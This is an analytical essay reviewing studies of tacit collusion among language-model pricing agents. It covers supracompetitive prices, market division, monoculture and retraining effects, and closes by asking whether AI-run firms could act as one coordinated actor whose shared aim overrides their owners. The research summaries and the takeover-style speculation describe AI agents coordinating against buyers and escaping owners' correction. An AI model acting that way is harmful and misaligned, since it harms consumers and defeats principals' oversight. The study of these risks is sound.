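A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion took more than twice as long to settle on a price as two models of equal size, but ended up at almost the same price. The larger model held its price fairly steady early on, while the smaller one experimented and then followed. In the end, the larger model charged slightly less than the smaller one. The gap in ability did not protect buyers in this test, but both models learned from DeepSeek-R1, so the test is weak evidence about unrelated models.

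Keppo and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price, compared with 36% when one was short-sighted and 42% when one had less data. They saw the same pattern here because differences between the agents again lowered prices. But a price 57% above the competitive level is 2.31, well above the price that maximizes joint profit. If both sellers charge it, their profit gain index is only about 0.14, compared with about 0.96 if both charge 36% above the competitive level. Making one agent short-sighted therefore brought the pair's prices much closer to those a single owner would choose.

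### Different models in one market

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (October 2026) was a stronger test of whether sellers need the same model. It put four sellers in a market, using inexpensive models from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek families. It compared markets where all four sellers used the same model, markets where two used one model and two used another, and a market where each used a different model.

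When all four sellers used the same model, the result depended heavily on the model. The profit gain index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. GPT sellers gained nothing, because their prices drifted above the joint-profit level and never settled. Taken together, the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the single-model ones. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Adding Gemini, which started with the highest prices, tended to raise the index, while adding Claude, which followed its rivals' prices down, tended to lower it.

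In mixed markets, Gemini kept prices up, but Claude and DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less, earned more. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new price cut only about one time in five.

These results suggest that diversity among models does not by itself protect buyers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that an earlier study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as matched pairs.

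Two firms can also use the same model and behave differently. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full price history and chose a new price each period kept prices high. Other agents saw only a summary and, every 25 periods, set probabilities from which software drew the prices. These agents moved towards the competitive price when they faced copies of themselves, and put more weight on lower prices after an attempt at a high one failed. An investigator who knew only which model each firm had bought would miss this difference.

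### Dividing markets, limiting output and bidding

Firms can avoid competing without agreeing on a price by staying out of each other's markets. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, gave two identical agents the same two products to sell. One agent could make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other agent's costs were the reverse. The agents chose how much of each product to make, and each product's price was 100 minus half its total output.

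Under competition, both firms sell both products at a price of about 63, and each earns about 1,444. If each firm makes only the product that costs it less to make, the price is 70 and each earns 1,800. In a run with GPT-4.1, the agents divided the products this way and never returned to a market they had left. Buyers' surplus, the gap between what they were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to 73% of its competitive level. Many of the six models that Lin and colleagues tested divided the markets, but only a few also restricted output enough to hurt buyers.

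Cost differences justify some specialization, but the agents divided the products even when the costs were 49 and 50, where competing firms would each have sold about half of each product. Such a division is fairly easy to maintain. In the market with costs of 40 and 50, a firm that started selling its rival's product again would gain 200 in that round, but would lose about 356 in every later round if the rival retaliated and competition resumed. A rival's return to a market is also easier to notice than a small price cut.

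In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had GPT-4 agents choose both output and investment for a single product. In two-firm markets, some agents produced only half the competitive amount, and average prices ranged from about 10% to more than 80% above the competitive level. Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents held back output deliberately, because their investment decisions were close to the best possible. That argument is weak, since the best investment was nearly always the maximum allowed, which is much easier to find than the best output. Better evidence is that the same model found the competitive output when it faced a program that always produced the competitive amount or one that always chose its best short-term reply.

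Prompt wording also affects how agents bid in auctions. In another experiment by Fish and colleagues, two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both. Competition should drive their bids up to the item's full value and leave no profit. Each agent's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value when the prompt pointed out that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when it pointed out that higher bids win more often. Two bidders who always offered almost nothing could each have averaged 50%, so even the agents given the first prompt were far from full collusion.

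A person wrote the prompts in all these experiments, but firms increasingly use software to improve their prompts. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had another language model read the records of each round of simulated markets and rewrite the advice given to both sellers. The model was meant to raise profit but was not allowed to use the advice to pass secrets. After three rounds, total profit had barely changed, but prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly level. The advice, which included keeping a stable discount and avoiding identical prices, also worked in markets the sellers had not seen.

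A vendor that tuned its product for customers' profits could end up with such advice without intending to coordinate its customers. But both sellers in the experiment received the same text, so they were more like firms sharing pricing software than independent firms.

### What happens with more sellers

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient agents from two to five. They reported prices 36% above the competitive level with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. All these figures use 1.47 as the competitive price, which is correct only for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join, so the figures understate how far the agents' prices were above it.

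| Sellers | Agents' price | Reported rise over 1.47 | Competitive price for that number | Rise over that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Three agents did better than two, settling on a price of 2.00, exactly what a single owner of three such firms would charge. They may have been helped by its being a round number. With four agents, prices took 542 periods to settle, and with five they had not settled after 1,000. Even then, the lowest of the five prices, the one in the table, was about 15% above the competitive level.

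As with simpler programs, extra sellers make undercutting more tempting. If all sellers charge the joint-profit price, a seller that undercuts the others can raise its profit for one period by about 22% in a market of two and about 70% in a market of four. With five sellers, the agents' written reasons often mentioned worries about being undercut.

Other experiments also suggest a decline, but its speed seems to depend on the model and the market. Four Claude sellers still collected 79% of the possible extra profit in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Deshpande and Jacobson found average prices 12–32% above the competitive level in a market with five firms of unequal size, but they ran it only three times. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* studied auctions in which language models decide when to accept a payout that a platform offers. The bidders coordinated in small auctions but returned to competing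 as their number grew.

None of the pricing and output experiments had more than six firms, so applying their results to 20 of 40 manufacturers is a large extrapolation. Still, they suggest that a hidden group of that size is unlikely if its members have to form it by watching prices, especially with 20 other manufacturers outside the group.

Deshpande and Jacobson's experiment gives some idea of how outsiders can affect collusion. The smallest firm, with 5% of the market, produced more than its competitive amount while the others limited their output, and its profit rose to more than twice the competitive level. The researchers then replaced the largest firm, which had 35% of the market, with a program that always chose its most profitable short-term response. Prices fell towards the competitive level. When they also replaced the second-largest firm, giving such programs 60% of the market,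 prices were almost fully competitive. Garra found that even a third seller choosing random prices around 1.47 was enough to push two language-model agents below the competitive price for that market.

There are two replies to this. One is that many markets have only a few sellers. A driver may have two or three petrol stations nearby, and a passenger may have a choice of two airlines. Coordination among three agents could do a lot of harm if it happened in thousands of local markets, even without a large group.

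The other reply is that one agent may run several firms. If four agents each ran ten of the 40 manufacturers and tried to maximize those ten firms' combined profit, the market would have only four decision-makers, few enough for some models to coordinate. But ten copies of a model, each instructed to maximize one firm's profit, would still be ten sellers, although their decisions may be similar. Cao and Hu have modelled this possibility for two sellers.

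### From the laboratory to real prices

In most of these simulations, demand and costs never change, each firm sells one product, and the agent's decision is final. Real firms may keep more control. Bichler and colleagues mention commercial designs in which an agent prepares a price change and a person approves it. Other sellers use AI to write a pricing rule, a practice that *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) describes as increasingly common. Unlike these agents, such a rule cannot change its strategy every period.

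Many of the experiments also used old or inexpensive models, and results vary so much between models that there is little reason to expect a particular percentage to hold for newer ones.

Firms could tell their agents not to collude, but this may push prices lower than they would like. When Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini such an instruction, two patient agents charged about 1.04, barely more than the cost of production and far below the competitive price. Garra tried a milder warning that the market was being monitored, which, with the profit prompt, more than halved the rise above the competitive price but did not eliminate it. ChatGPT told Fish and colleagues that it would not lead a seller to collude, but such reassurance is of little help to firms.

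The pricing experiments may understate the risk of collusion in one respect, because they prevented agents from messaging each other, which real agents may be able to do. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 simulation by the company Andon Labs in which language models could communicate and did so to collude.

Evidence from real markets is still thin. Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, and Anthropic let Claude set prices in a small shop, but Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such uses were too recent to have produced large-scale public data. The nearest field evidence from 2026 is a study by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, which Fish and colleagues cite. It found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI had grown more than tenfold since 2010 and that mark-ups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Much of that period came before language models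 could set prices, and mark-ups can also rise because a firm learns more about its customers.

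## How similar AI systems make matching decisions without any link

Firms that never see each other's prices can still charge the same price if they run the same software on the same information. They do not need to exchange messages, threaten each other or pool their data. Software with no randomness gives the same output for the same input, however many firms use it. If 20 of 40 manufacturers gave copies of one such model identical instructions and an identical market report, anyone could work out what all 20 would do by running another copy on the same inputs.

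Computer scientists use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. Decisions made with language models match less closely than decisions made with a fixed formula would, because the models normally generate words with some randomness and firms give them different instructions.

Two copies of a model that each work out the competitive price in the two-firm market will both charge 4, which doesn't harm buyers. They could also both charge a higher price because they share a mistake, each takes into account that the other is a copy, or someone retrains the model on results that their matching prices have distorted.

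### How often copies agree

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 language models with human volunteers. Both groups answered questions that had many valid answers, such as naming a letter of the alphabet or a city. Some participants earned a reward for any valid answer, some for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and some for giving a different one. Partners could not communicate.

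When matching was rewarded, two copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for two humans. When differing was rewarded, copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with only 3.5% for humans. Every model also agreed with its own copies more often than humans agreed with one another when neither was rewarded. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly.

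If any two copies of a model agree 72% of the time, some copies in a large group would still give different answers. For example, if each copy gives the model's most common answer 85% of the time and an unusual one otherwise, two copies agree about 72% of the time. Twenty copies would all agree only about 4% of the time, but on average 17 of them would give the most common answer.

These games are easier than pricing because both partners have the same interests. A player whose partner names Paris has no reason to name anything else, whereas a firm whose rival charges 6 could earn more by charging slightly less. Telling the models that they faced an identical copy changed their written reasoning but had little effect on the results. They seem to have matched mainly because they had the same tendencies.

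In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found that copies of a model can also make matching decisions because of a detail irrelevant to the task. They had each of four copies in a group decide separately whether to take part in an activity. The group did best if a third of its members took part. Each prompt could include a long identification number. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to divide this number by the largest possible one and take part if the result was below a third.

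When each agent had its own random number, the groups did about as well as if the agents had chosen independently. When all four agents had the same number, 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with the 19% and 22% expected from independent choices. Another common type of identifier begins with the time it was created, so four created in the same millisecond are different numbers with the same leading digits. When the agents had these identifiers, 95% of GPT-6 Sol agents and 93% of Gemini agents took part.

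A time stamp or record number in a data feed could therefore act as an unintended signal. Identical prompts alone were not enough to coordinate decisions. Without any identifier, 39% of GPT-6 Sol groups were unanimous, close to the 33% expected by chance.

### When firms share a mistake

Models from different developers also resemble each other. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Ballestero and colleagues, found that when language models get a question wrong, their answers are highly correlated. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) scored how similarly five models answered several sets of questions. Scores ranged from 62% to 99% for personality, moral choices and decision theory, but the models agreed much less often on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Similarity on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of similarity on another,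 and none of these tests involved estimating demand.

In the two-firm market, a pricing error can raise profits if both firms share it. Suppose a pricing program overestimates demand, using 15 instead of 12 in each firm's sales formula. It will recommend a price of 5 instead of 4. If only one firm uses the program and its rival charges 4, that firm earns 30 instead of 32 and has a reason to replace the program. If both firms use it, both charge 5 and each earns 35.

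The opposite error, mistaking the 12 for a 9, would lead both firms to charge 3 and earn 27. So shared errors need not raise the average price if they are equally likely in either direction. But firms are more likely to keep software that has made them money, so overestimates may last longer than underestimates.

*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) models firms that use predictions about each customer to set that customer's price. Firms that train on similar data or start from similar models make correlated predictions, and in the model a higher correlation leaves consumers worse off. As consumers become more sensitive to price, firms have more reason to accept less accurate predictions in exchange for coordination. A firm might then deliberately choose a worse model because its rivals use it.

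### Whether a copy's choice is a reason to cooperate

Suppose each firm in the two-firm market can charge only 4 or 6. They earn 36 each if both charge 6 and 32 each if both charge 4. If their prices differ, the cheaper firm earns 40 and the other 24. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting (here, charging 4) whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Now suppose two copies of one model set the prices, and each knows that the other is a copy. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what it indicates about the world. A copy that chooses 6 can expect its twin to choose 6 too, so it compares 36 with 32 and charges 6. Causal decision theory judges an act only by what it causes. Charging 6 doesn't raise the twin's price, and charging 4 earns more whichever price the twin charges, so the copy charges 4. Evidentialists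 can point out that their copies earn more, and causal theorists can reply that each of those copies could have earned still more by charging 4. Kundu and colleagues note that philosophers still disagree about this, and that many people treated the problem as a curiosity because humans and companies hardly ever meet their exact copies.

### Nine models and a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues tested what language models do in this situation. In their version, both players get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The researchers told each model that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They also told it that each agent was trying to maximise its own points and that both had the same information. They collected ten answers from each of nine models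 at every similarity level.

Six of the nine models never cooperated at 0% similarity and always did at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, 70% of the time, but fell back to zero at higher similarity. GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, sometimes cooperated and sometimes didn't at every similarity level.

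Several of the models wrote out the same calculation. If the other agent copies the choice with probability s and otherwise defects, cooperating earns 2s points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating earns more when s is above 50%. When the researchers raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 or 10 points, the calculated threshold fell to 20% or 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost every time once similarity reached 10–30%.

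GPT-5.4 mini reasoned as causal decision theory recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so at 100% similarity, writing that two identical reasoners would both see that defecting was better and defect. Their similarity led them to the same choice, and the outcome was worse for both. In a market, buyers would benefit from that outcome.

More capable models may be less inclined to reason this way. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to be more favourable to evidential decision theory.

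But some of the cooperation had little to do with careful reasoning. Gemini, Grok and Qwen often cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores described as based on random coin tosses. When the prompt described how different the agents were instead of how similar, Gemma stopped cooperating unless the difference was zero.

The researchers also calculated scores from the models' actual answers to test questions and had the models play each other. Players captured about 72% of the possible gain from cooperating when the scores were based on moral choices or personality tests, but almost none when the scores were based on agreement on Humanity's Last Exam. Competing firms' agents would not normally receive such a score, though they might guess that a rival uses the same model.

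### The price that similar agents would choose

Kundu and colleagues defined a similarity equilibrium to describe this behaviour. The similarity value b is the probability an agent assigns to another agent making the same change of decision as it does. A choice shared by all agents is an equilibrium if none expects to gain by changing it, given that each of the others will make the same change with probability b and otherwise stay put. This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium when b = 0, but when b = 1 the agents must pick whichever shared choice is best for them all.

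Kundu and colleagues apply the idea to games with a fixed list of options. The calculation below extends it to firms that can set any price. Neither this extension nor the comparison with common ownership comes from their paper.

Suppose both firms in the two-firm market charge p, and one considers changing to q. It expects the rival to charge q with probability b and p otherwise, so its expected profit is

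q × (12 − 2q + bq + (1 − b)p).

At an equilibrium, the firm cannot gain by moving q slightly away from p. The rate at which its expected profit changes there is 12 − 3p + bp, which is zero when

p = 12 ÷ (3 − b).

If the firms share an investor and a manager therefore gives weight κ to the rival's profit, that manager charges 12 ÷ (3 − κ). The two prices are equal whenever b = κ.

| Similarity value b, or profit weight κ | Price | Profit gain index |
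|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 5.45 | 0.93 |
| 0.95 | 5.85 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 |

The match holds for any sales formula, as long as the two firms are identical and charge the same price. Suppose a firm's profit changes at rate A with its own price and at rate B with its rival's price. An agent that expects to be copied with probability b stops changing its price when A + bB = 0. A manager with a common owner also counts the rival's profit, with weight κ. Because the firms are identical, the firm's price affects the rival's profit at rate B too, so the manager stops when A + κB = 0. These two first-order conditions are the same equation when b = κ.

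Two identical firms with no shareholder in common could therefore charge the same prices as two firms that do share a shareholder. An investigator who looked only at the prices could not tell the two cases apart.

The result depends on agents treating their similarity as a reason to act. Two copies that follow causal decision theory will charge 4, however similar they are. First-order conditions also identify only candidate prices. In the two-firm market, the candidate is an equilibrium because expected profit has a single peak. Other games may have no equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues prove that none exists in a game where two sellers choose among four prices and b lies between 0.4 and 0.5.

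The match also fails when the firms differ. In the earlier example, a unit costs the first firm nothing and the second firm 4. If each firm's agent cares only about its own firm's profit and is certain that the other will match any price change by the same amount, the agents settle on prices of 6.5 and 7.5.

| Unequal costs | Prices | Profits | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 4.53 and 6.13 | 41.1 and 9.1 | 50.2 |
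| Similar agents, b = 1 | 6.50 and 7.50 | 42.25 and 12.25 | 54.5 |
| Single owner, κ = 1 | 6 and 8 | 48 and 8 | 56 |

Both firms gain from having similar agents, whereas a single owner would sacrifice some of the second firm's profit. An agent with a high b predicts that its rival will move with it, but gives no weight to the rival's profit. When firms are identical, similar agents can therefore set the same prices as a single owner, even though neither agent aims to maximize the firms' combined profit.

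### Groups of more than two

The models cooperated much less when Kundu and colleagues added a third player. Each player could put one unit into a common pot. The researchers then increased the pot by half and divided it equally among the players. By the similarity calculation, contributing is the better choice when b is above 50%, the same threshold as in the two-player game. But DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped contributing altogether. Only Gemini contributed at high rates when similarity was 60% or higher.

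One possible reason is that at 50% similarity, the chance that both other players follow is only 25%, which looks discouraging. That chance should not change the decision, because each extra contribution adds the same amount to a player's share, so only the average number of followers matters.

Players outside the group are a better reason for caution. Suppose the same game has 40 players, of whom 20 are perfect copies and 20 never contribute. If each copy contributes 1, the pot grows from 20 to 30 and everyone receives 0.75, so each copy loses 0.25. The copies would gain from contributing only if they made up at least 27 of the 40 players.

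A minority of firms can more easily gain from raising prices together if the increase is small. When their products differ somewhat, a small rise above the competitive price costs each firm almost nothing, and each gains some customers from the others in the group that raise their prices. Twenty similar manufacturers could therefore gain from a modest joint rise even if the other 20 in their market did not follow. They could not if all 40 sold identical goods and the other 20 had enough capacity to serve every buyer.

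The theory's guarantee also weakens as groups grow. Kundu and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far a similarity equilibrium can fall short of the best common choice. At b = 0.95, the shortfall for each of two players is at most 5% of the difference between the game's highest and lowest payoffs. For 20 players, the limit is 62%, which is too loose to be much use. These limits cover the worst case, and the shortfall would be smaller in many games.

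### Retraining a model on its own results

Even agents that never consider their likeness could be led to high prices by it. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, analysed two sellers that take their prices from one pre-trained model. The process works as follows:

1. In each round, the model is in either a high-price or a low-price mode.
2. It gives each seller a recommendation that follows the mode with a probability called output fidelity. Departures from the mode are independent, so the sellers sometimes get different advice.
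3. The sellers charge the recommended prices and earn their profits.
4. After a batch of rounds, the model's developer retrains it. If high-price recommendations have earned more on average than low-price ones, the high-price mode becomes more likely. Otherwise it becomes less likely.

In Cao and Hu's main example, each seller earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. A seller therefore earns 0.5 more by charging the low price, whatever its rival charges. But the high price may look more profitable in the retraining data, as the following figures show for a model that starts out equally likely to be in either mode.

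| Output fidelity | Sellers get the same advice | Average profit at the high price | Average profit at the low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% of rounds | 2.37 | 2.63 |
| 85% | 74.5% of rounds | 2.62 | 2.38 |

At 85% fidelity, a seller told to charge the high price usually has a rival that is charging it too, so high prices appear to earn more. The retraining rule attributes the effect of the rival's matching price to the recommendation itself. Evidential decision theory recommends the same comparison, but here it comes from averages in the data, and no agent reasons about copies. If the developer changed one seller's price at random and left the other's alone, the data would show that undercutting is profitable.

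Cao and Hu calculate the fidelity at which the apparent advantage switches sides. If r measures how profitable the high price is, on a scale from 1 to 2, the threshold is

(1 + √((2 − r) ÷ r)) ÷ 2.

In the example, r is 1.5 and the fidelity threshold is about 0.789, at which the sellers get the same advice in two thirds of rounds. Below the threshold, retraining always leads to low prices eventually, while above it both high and low prices can persist, depending on where the model starts. At 85% fidelity, a model that starts in the high-price mode less than about 15% of the time drifts towards low prices. One that starts above that level tends to settle in the high-price mode about 85% of the time. The sellers still receive some low-price recommendations, which would make the pattern harder to detect. With perfect fidelity, the model always ends up recommending the high price.

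Small batches make the result depend more on chance, because a few unusual rounds can push the model from one outcome to the other. In Cao and Hu's simulations, which started with both modes equally likely, only 15% of runs ended with high prices when the model was retrained after every round, compared with all of them when each batch had 64 rounds. Developers release major updates only every 6–12 months, which Cao and Hu count as very large batches.

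Firms can raise fidelity without intending to collude. A company that wants consistent prices may set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, close to zero. Overriding the model's recommendations lowers fidelity, but if fidelity were otherwise perfect, each seller would have to replace the recommendation with a coin toss about 42% of the time to get below the threshold in the example.

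The assumption that both sellers' copies share a mode in each round is hard to justify, because separate requests to a real model do not share their randomness. If the temperature were zero and the inputs never changed, the model would recommend the same price every time, and retraining would have no other price to compare it with. Something that varies from round to round would have to shift both copies in the same direction. This might be market news or a shared record number like those in the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues.

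The developer would also need data on the sellers' prices and how well those prices worked. Cao and Hu point out that several AI companies train on customers' conversations by default. But the Anthropic policy they cite covers consumer accounts, and two sellers' results would be a tiny part of a general-purpose model's training data. The theory fits a specialised pricing vendor better, which could retrain its product mainly on its clients' sales.

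In the June revision of *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, Cao and Hu (2026) conclude that using different AI providers, adding noise to recommendations or following them less closely all push the market towards competitive prices. Their analysis covers only two sellers and two prices, and they leave open whether more sellers would weaken the effect of shared AI on prices.

### What breaks the match

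Copies with different instructions or information may stop matching. Ballestero and colleagues found that models agreed less often when given different human personas to imitate. Differences in firms' costs also ought to change their prices. In the example with unequal costs, two copies of a program that correctly calculates competitive prices will charge 4.53 and 6.13. Agents with the same costs can also set different prices if only one has been told to care about the future, as in the pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues.

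Moving to a new version of a model can change an agent's behavior as much as changing suppliers. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models were fairly similar at coordinating and at reasoning several steps ahead, but their cooperation rates in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Two firms that bought models from the same developer a year apart could therefore have agents that behave very differently, but if both firms accept automatic updates, their agents will change together.

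Randomness also makes the systems' decisions match less often, but asking for it may not be enough. Ballestero and colleagues found that a higher temperature reduced agreement, though copies remained worse than humans at giving different answers when different answers were rewarded. Ezaki and colleagues told agents to act with a probability of one third, randomly and independently. When the agents shared an identifier, 61% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 69% of Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with the 18% and 40% expected by chance. Giving each agent its own random number worked much better.

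Using different models may not prevent matching decisions if the models react to the same input in the same way. When Ezaki and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models the same identifiers, the models agreed in 91–95% of cases, compared with 53% expected by chance. The researchers did not test groups that mixed the models.

Similarity is a handicap when a joint plan requires firms to do different things. If two firms are dividing a market, one needs to take the north and the other the south, but two copies of the same AI system with identical information may both choose the north. *The Symmetry Trap* proves a version of this for learning agents that start out identical in games that reward them for choosing different actions. The agents stay identical as they learn and settle on a poor outcome in which they all choose with the same probabilities. Small differences in design are not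 enough for them to escape this outcome.

In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the agents that divided two products between themselves had different costs, so each had an obvious product to choose. Arbitrary labels can also lead copies of the same model to act differently. When Ezaki and colleagues numbered four GPT-6 Sol agents from 1 to 4, the agents took part in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of groups respectively. They took different roles quite reliably, but too many took part to meet the group's target of one third.

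Real firms have names, addresses and registration numbers that could serve as labels. Twenty copies could use these labels to decide which factory should cut its output, but they would first have to settle on the same rule for turning labels into roles. A rule based on costs would be more profitable, but it would require each copy to know the other firms' costs.

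## Whether AI-run firms could pursue one aim as a single actor

Copies of one model can make matching decisions at many firms, and a few pricing agents can keep prices high, while each agent still works only for its own firm. For 20 of the 40 manufacturers to become a single actor, serving one aim even at a cost to some of them, five things would have to be true:

1. The firms give AI agents broad authority over what they buy, make, sell and build.
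2. The agents come from a few models or developers.
3. The agents share an aim, or answer to a common controller, and this overrides the interest of each firm's owner.
4. The agents can divide work between firms and keep to a plan.
5. Owners, auditors and rivals do not correct them.

The common aim is the hardest of these to establish. An AI system could have complete authority over a firm and still compete fiercely with an identical system running another firm.

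### How much authority firms give to AI agents

Agents already do a large share of the work that businesses buy from AI models. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that agents account for 80% of the tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of models. Use by agents has grown 37-fold since it overtook direct use by people in February. Menlo, a venture capital firm, has invested in Anthropic, and the software developers on OpenRouter are not typical of business as a whole.

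In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, however, Stevens (2026) concludes from payment records that employees still start and supervise most AI work. The records come from Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software. If agents worked around the clock without people, about 14% of the week's tokens would be used on Sunday. Among Ramp's customers, Sunday's share was 9.8% in late 2025 and had fallen to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card payments. This doesn't prove that people are supervising the work, because an agent that answers customers or changes prices as orders arrive would also be busiest on weekdays. But if unsupervised agents were taking over, Sunday's share should have risen.

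Token counts are a poor measure of how much authority an AI has. A coding agent can use millions of tokens without being able to sign a contract, while an agent that sets a factory's output might need only a few thousand a day. Most AI spending still goes on software work. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. The argument depends on AI being in charge of purchasing, production and investment at a manufacturer, and none of these figures shows that.

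### How few suppliers there are

Business spending on language models is highly concentrated among a few suppliers. Menlo estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses pay for direct access to the models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 4,067, more than twice the level at which US regulators call a market highly concentrated. Menlo's report draws on a September survey of nearly 400 US business decision-makers, according to a Chinese news article, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). Open-weight models, which firms can download and run themselves, have 19% of usage but only 4% of spending because they are cheap. Spending on them is also concentrated, with 61% going to one Chinese model family, Kimi.

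However, spending shares mostly reflect a few heavy users. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from Ramp's customers, and that most of these are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. In October, 44.8% of the businesses in the index paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, while 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least half of the paying businesses must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that the index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts any payment during the month, so it can't show which model makes which decisions.

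A survey of agent platforms, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026), comes closer to that question. Of the 162 enterprises that named the main platform on which they run agents, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. If the 40 manufacturers chose in the same proportions, about 13 would use the most popular platform, or 22 using Menlo's spending shares. A group of about 20 with one supplier is therefore quite plausible. But a supplier sells several models, customers give them different instructions, and two versions of one developer's model can differ greatly in how readily they cooperate.

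### A chip maker, a robot maker and a power supplier

Even 20 identical agents would not make a single actor if each only did what paid its own firm. A small example with three firms shows the difference. A power supplier, a chip maker and a robot maker have different owners, and every robot requires one unit of power and one chip. Each firm adds its own charge to the price of a robot, and customers buy

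12 − (sum of the three charges)

robots. Production costs nothing. If each firm picks its most profitable charge, taking the others' as given, all three charge 3. The robot costs 9, customers buy 3, and each firm earns 9.

Now suppose the firms cooperate and each charges 2. The price falls to 6, customers buy 6 robots and each firm earns 12. Buyers gain too, because the firms supply parts of one product and a high charge by any of them reduces the others' sales. A firm could cheat by charging 4 while the others charge 2, and it would earn 16 until they responded. But if cheating makes everyone go back to charging 3 for good, an agent that cares only about its own firm does better by continuing to charge 2, as long as it values the next period's profit at 57% or more of this period's.

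Then a data centre offers the supplier 30 per period for all 6 units of power it can produce, and will not accept fewer. Robot production would stop, so the three firms would earn 30 between them instead of 36, but the supplier alone would earn 30 instead of 12. An independent supplier will accept unless the other two pay it at least 18 to refuse, which would raise its income from 12 to 30. They can afford this, since they earn 24 between them from robots. A payment of 20, for example, would be an ordinary bargain that leaves all three better off than if robot production stopped. If the supplier instead refuses the offer, keeps earning 12, and gets no payment or later favour in return, it has given up profit for the group.

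| Data centre's offer | Supplier seeking its own profit | One owner of all three firms | Group that wants robots built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| 30 | Accepts, unless the others pay it at least 18 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 60 | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

Any owner who wanted money would accept the offer of 60. Refusing it would make sense only for a group that valued the robots for some other reason, so the response to the offer would show which of these two kinds of aim the group shared.

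### Wei Dai's arguments for joint action

In 2019 the computer engineer Wei Dai gave several reasons to expect AI systems to act together on a scale that people can't match. One was that they could merge their goals. An agent's utility function scores every outcome by how much the agent wants it. Two AIs could hand their resources to a successor that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and neither could then cheat the other.

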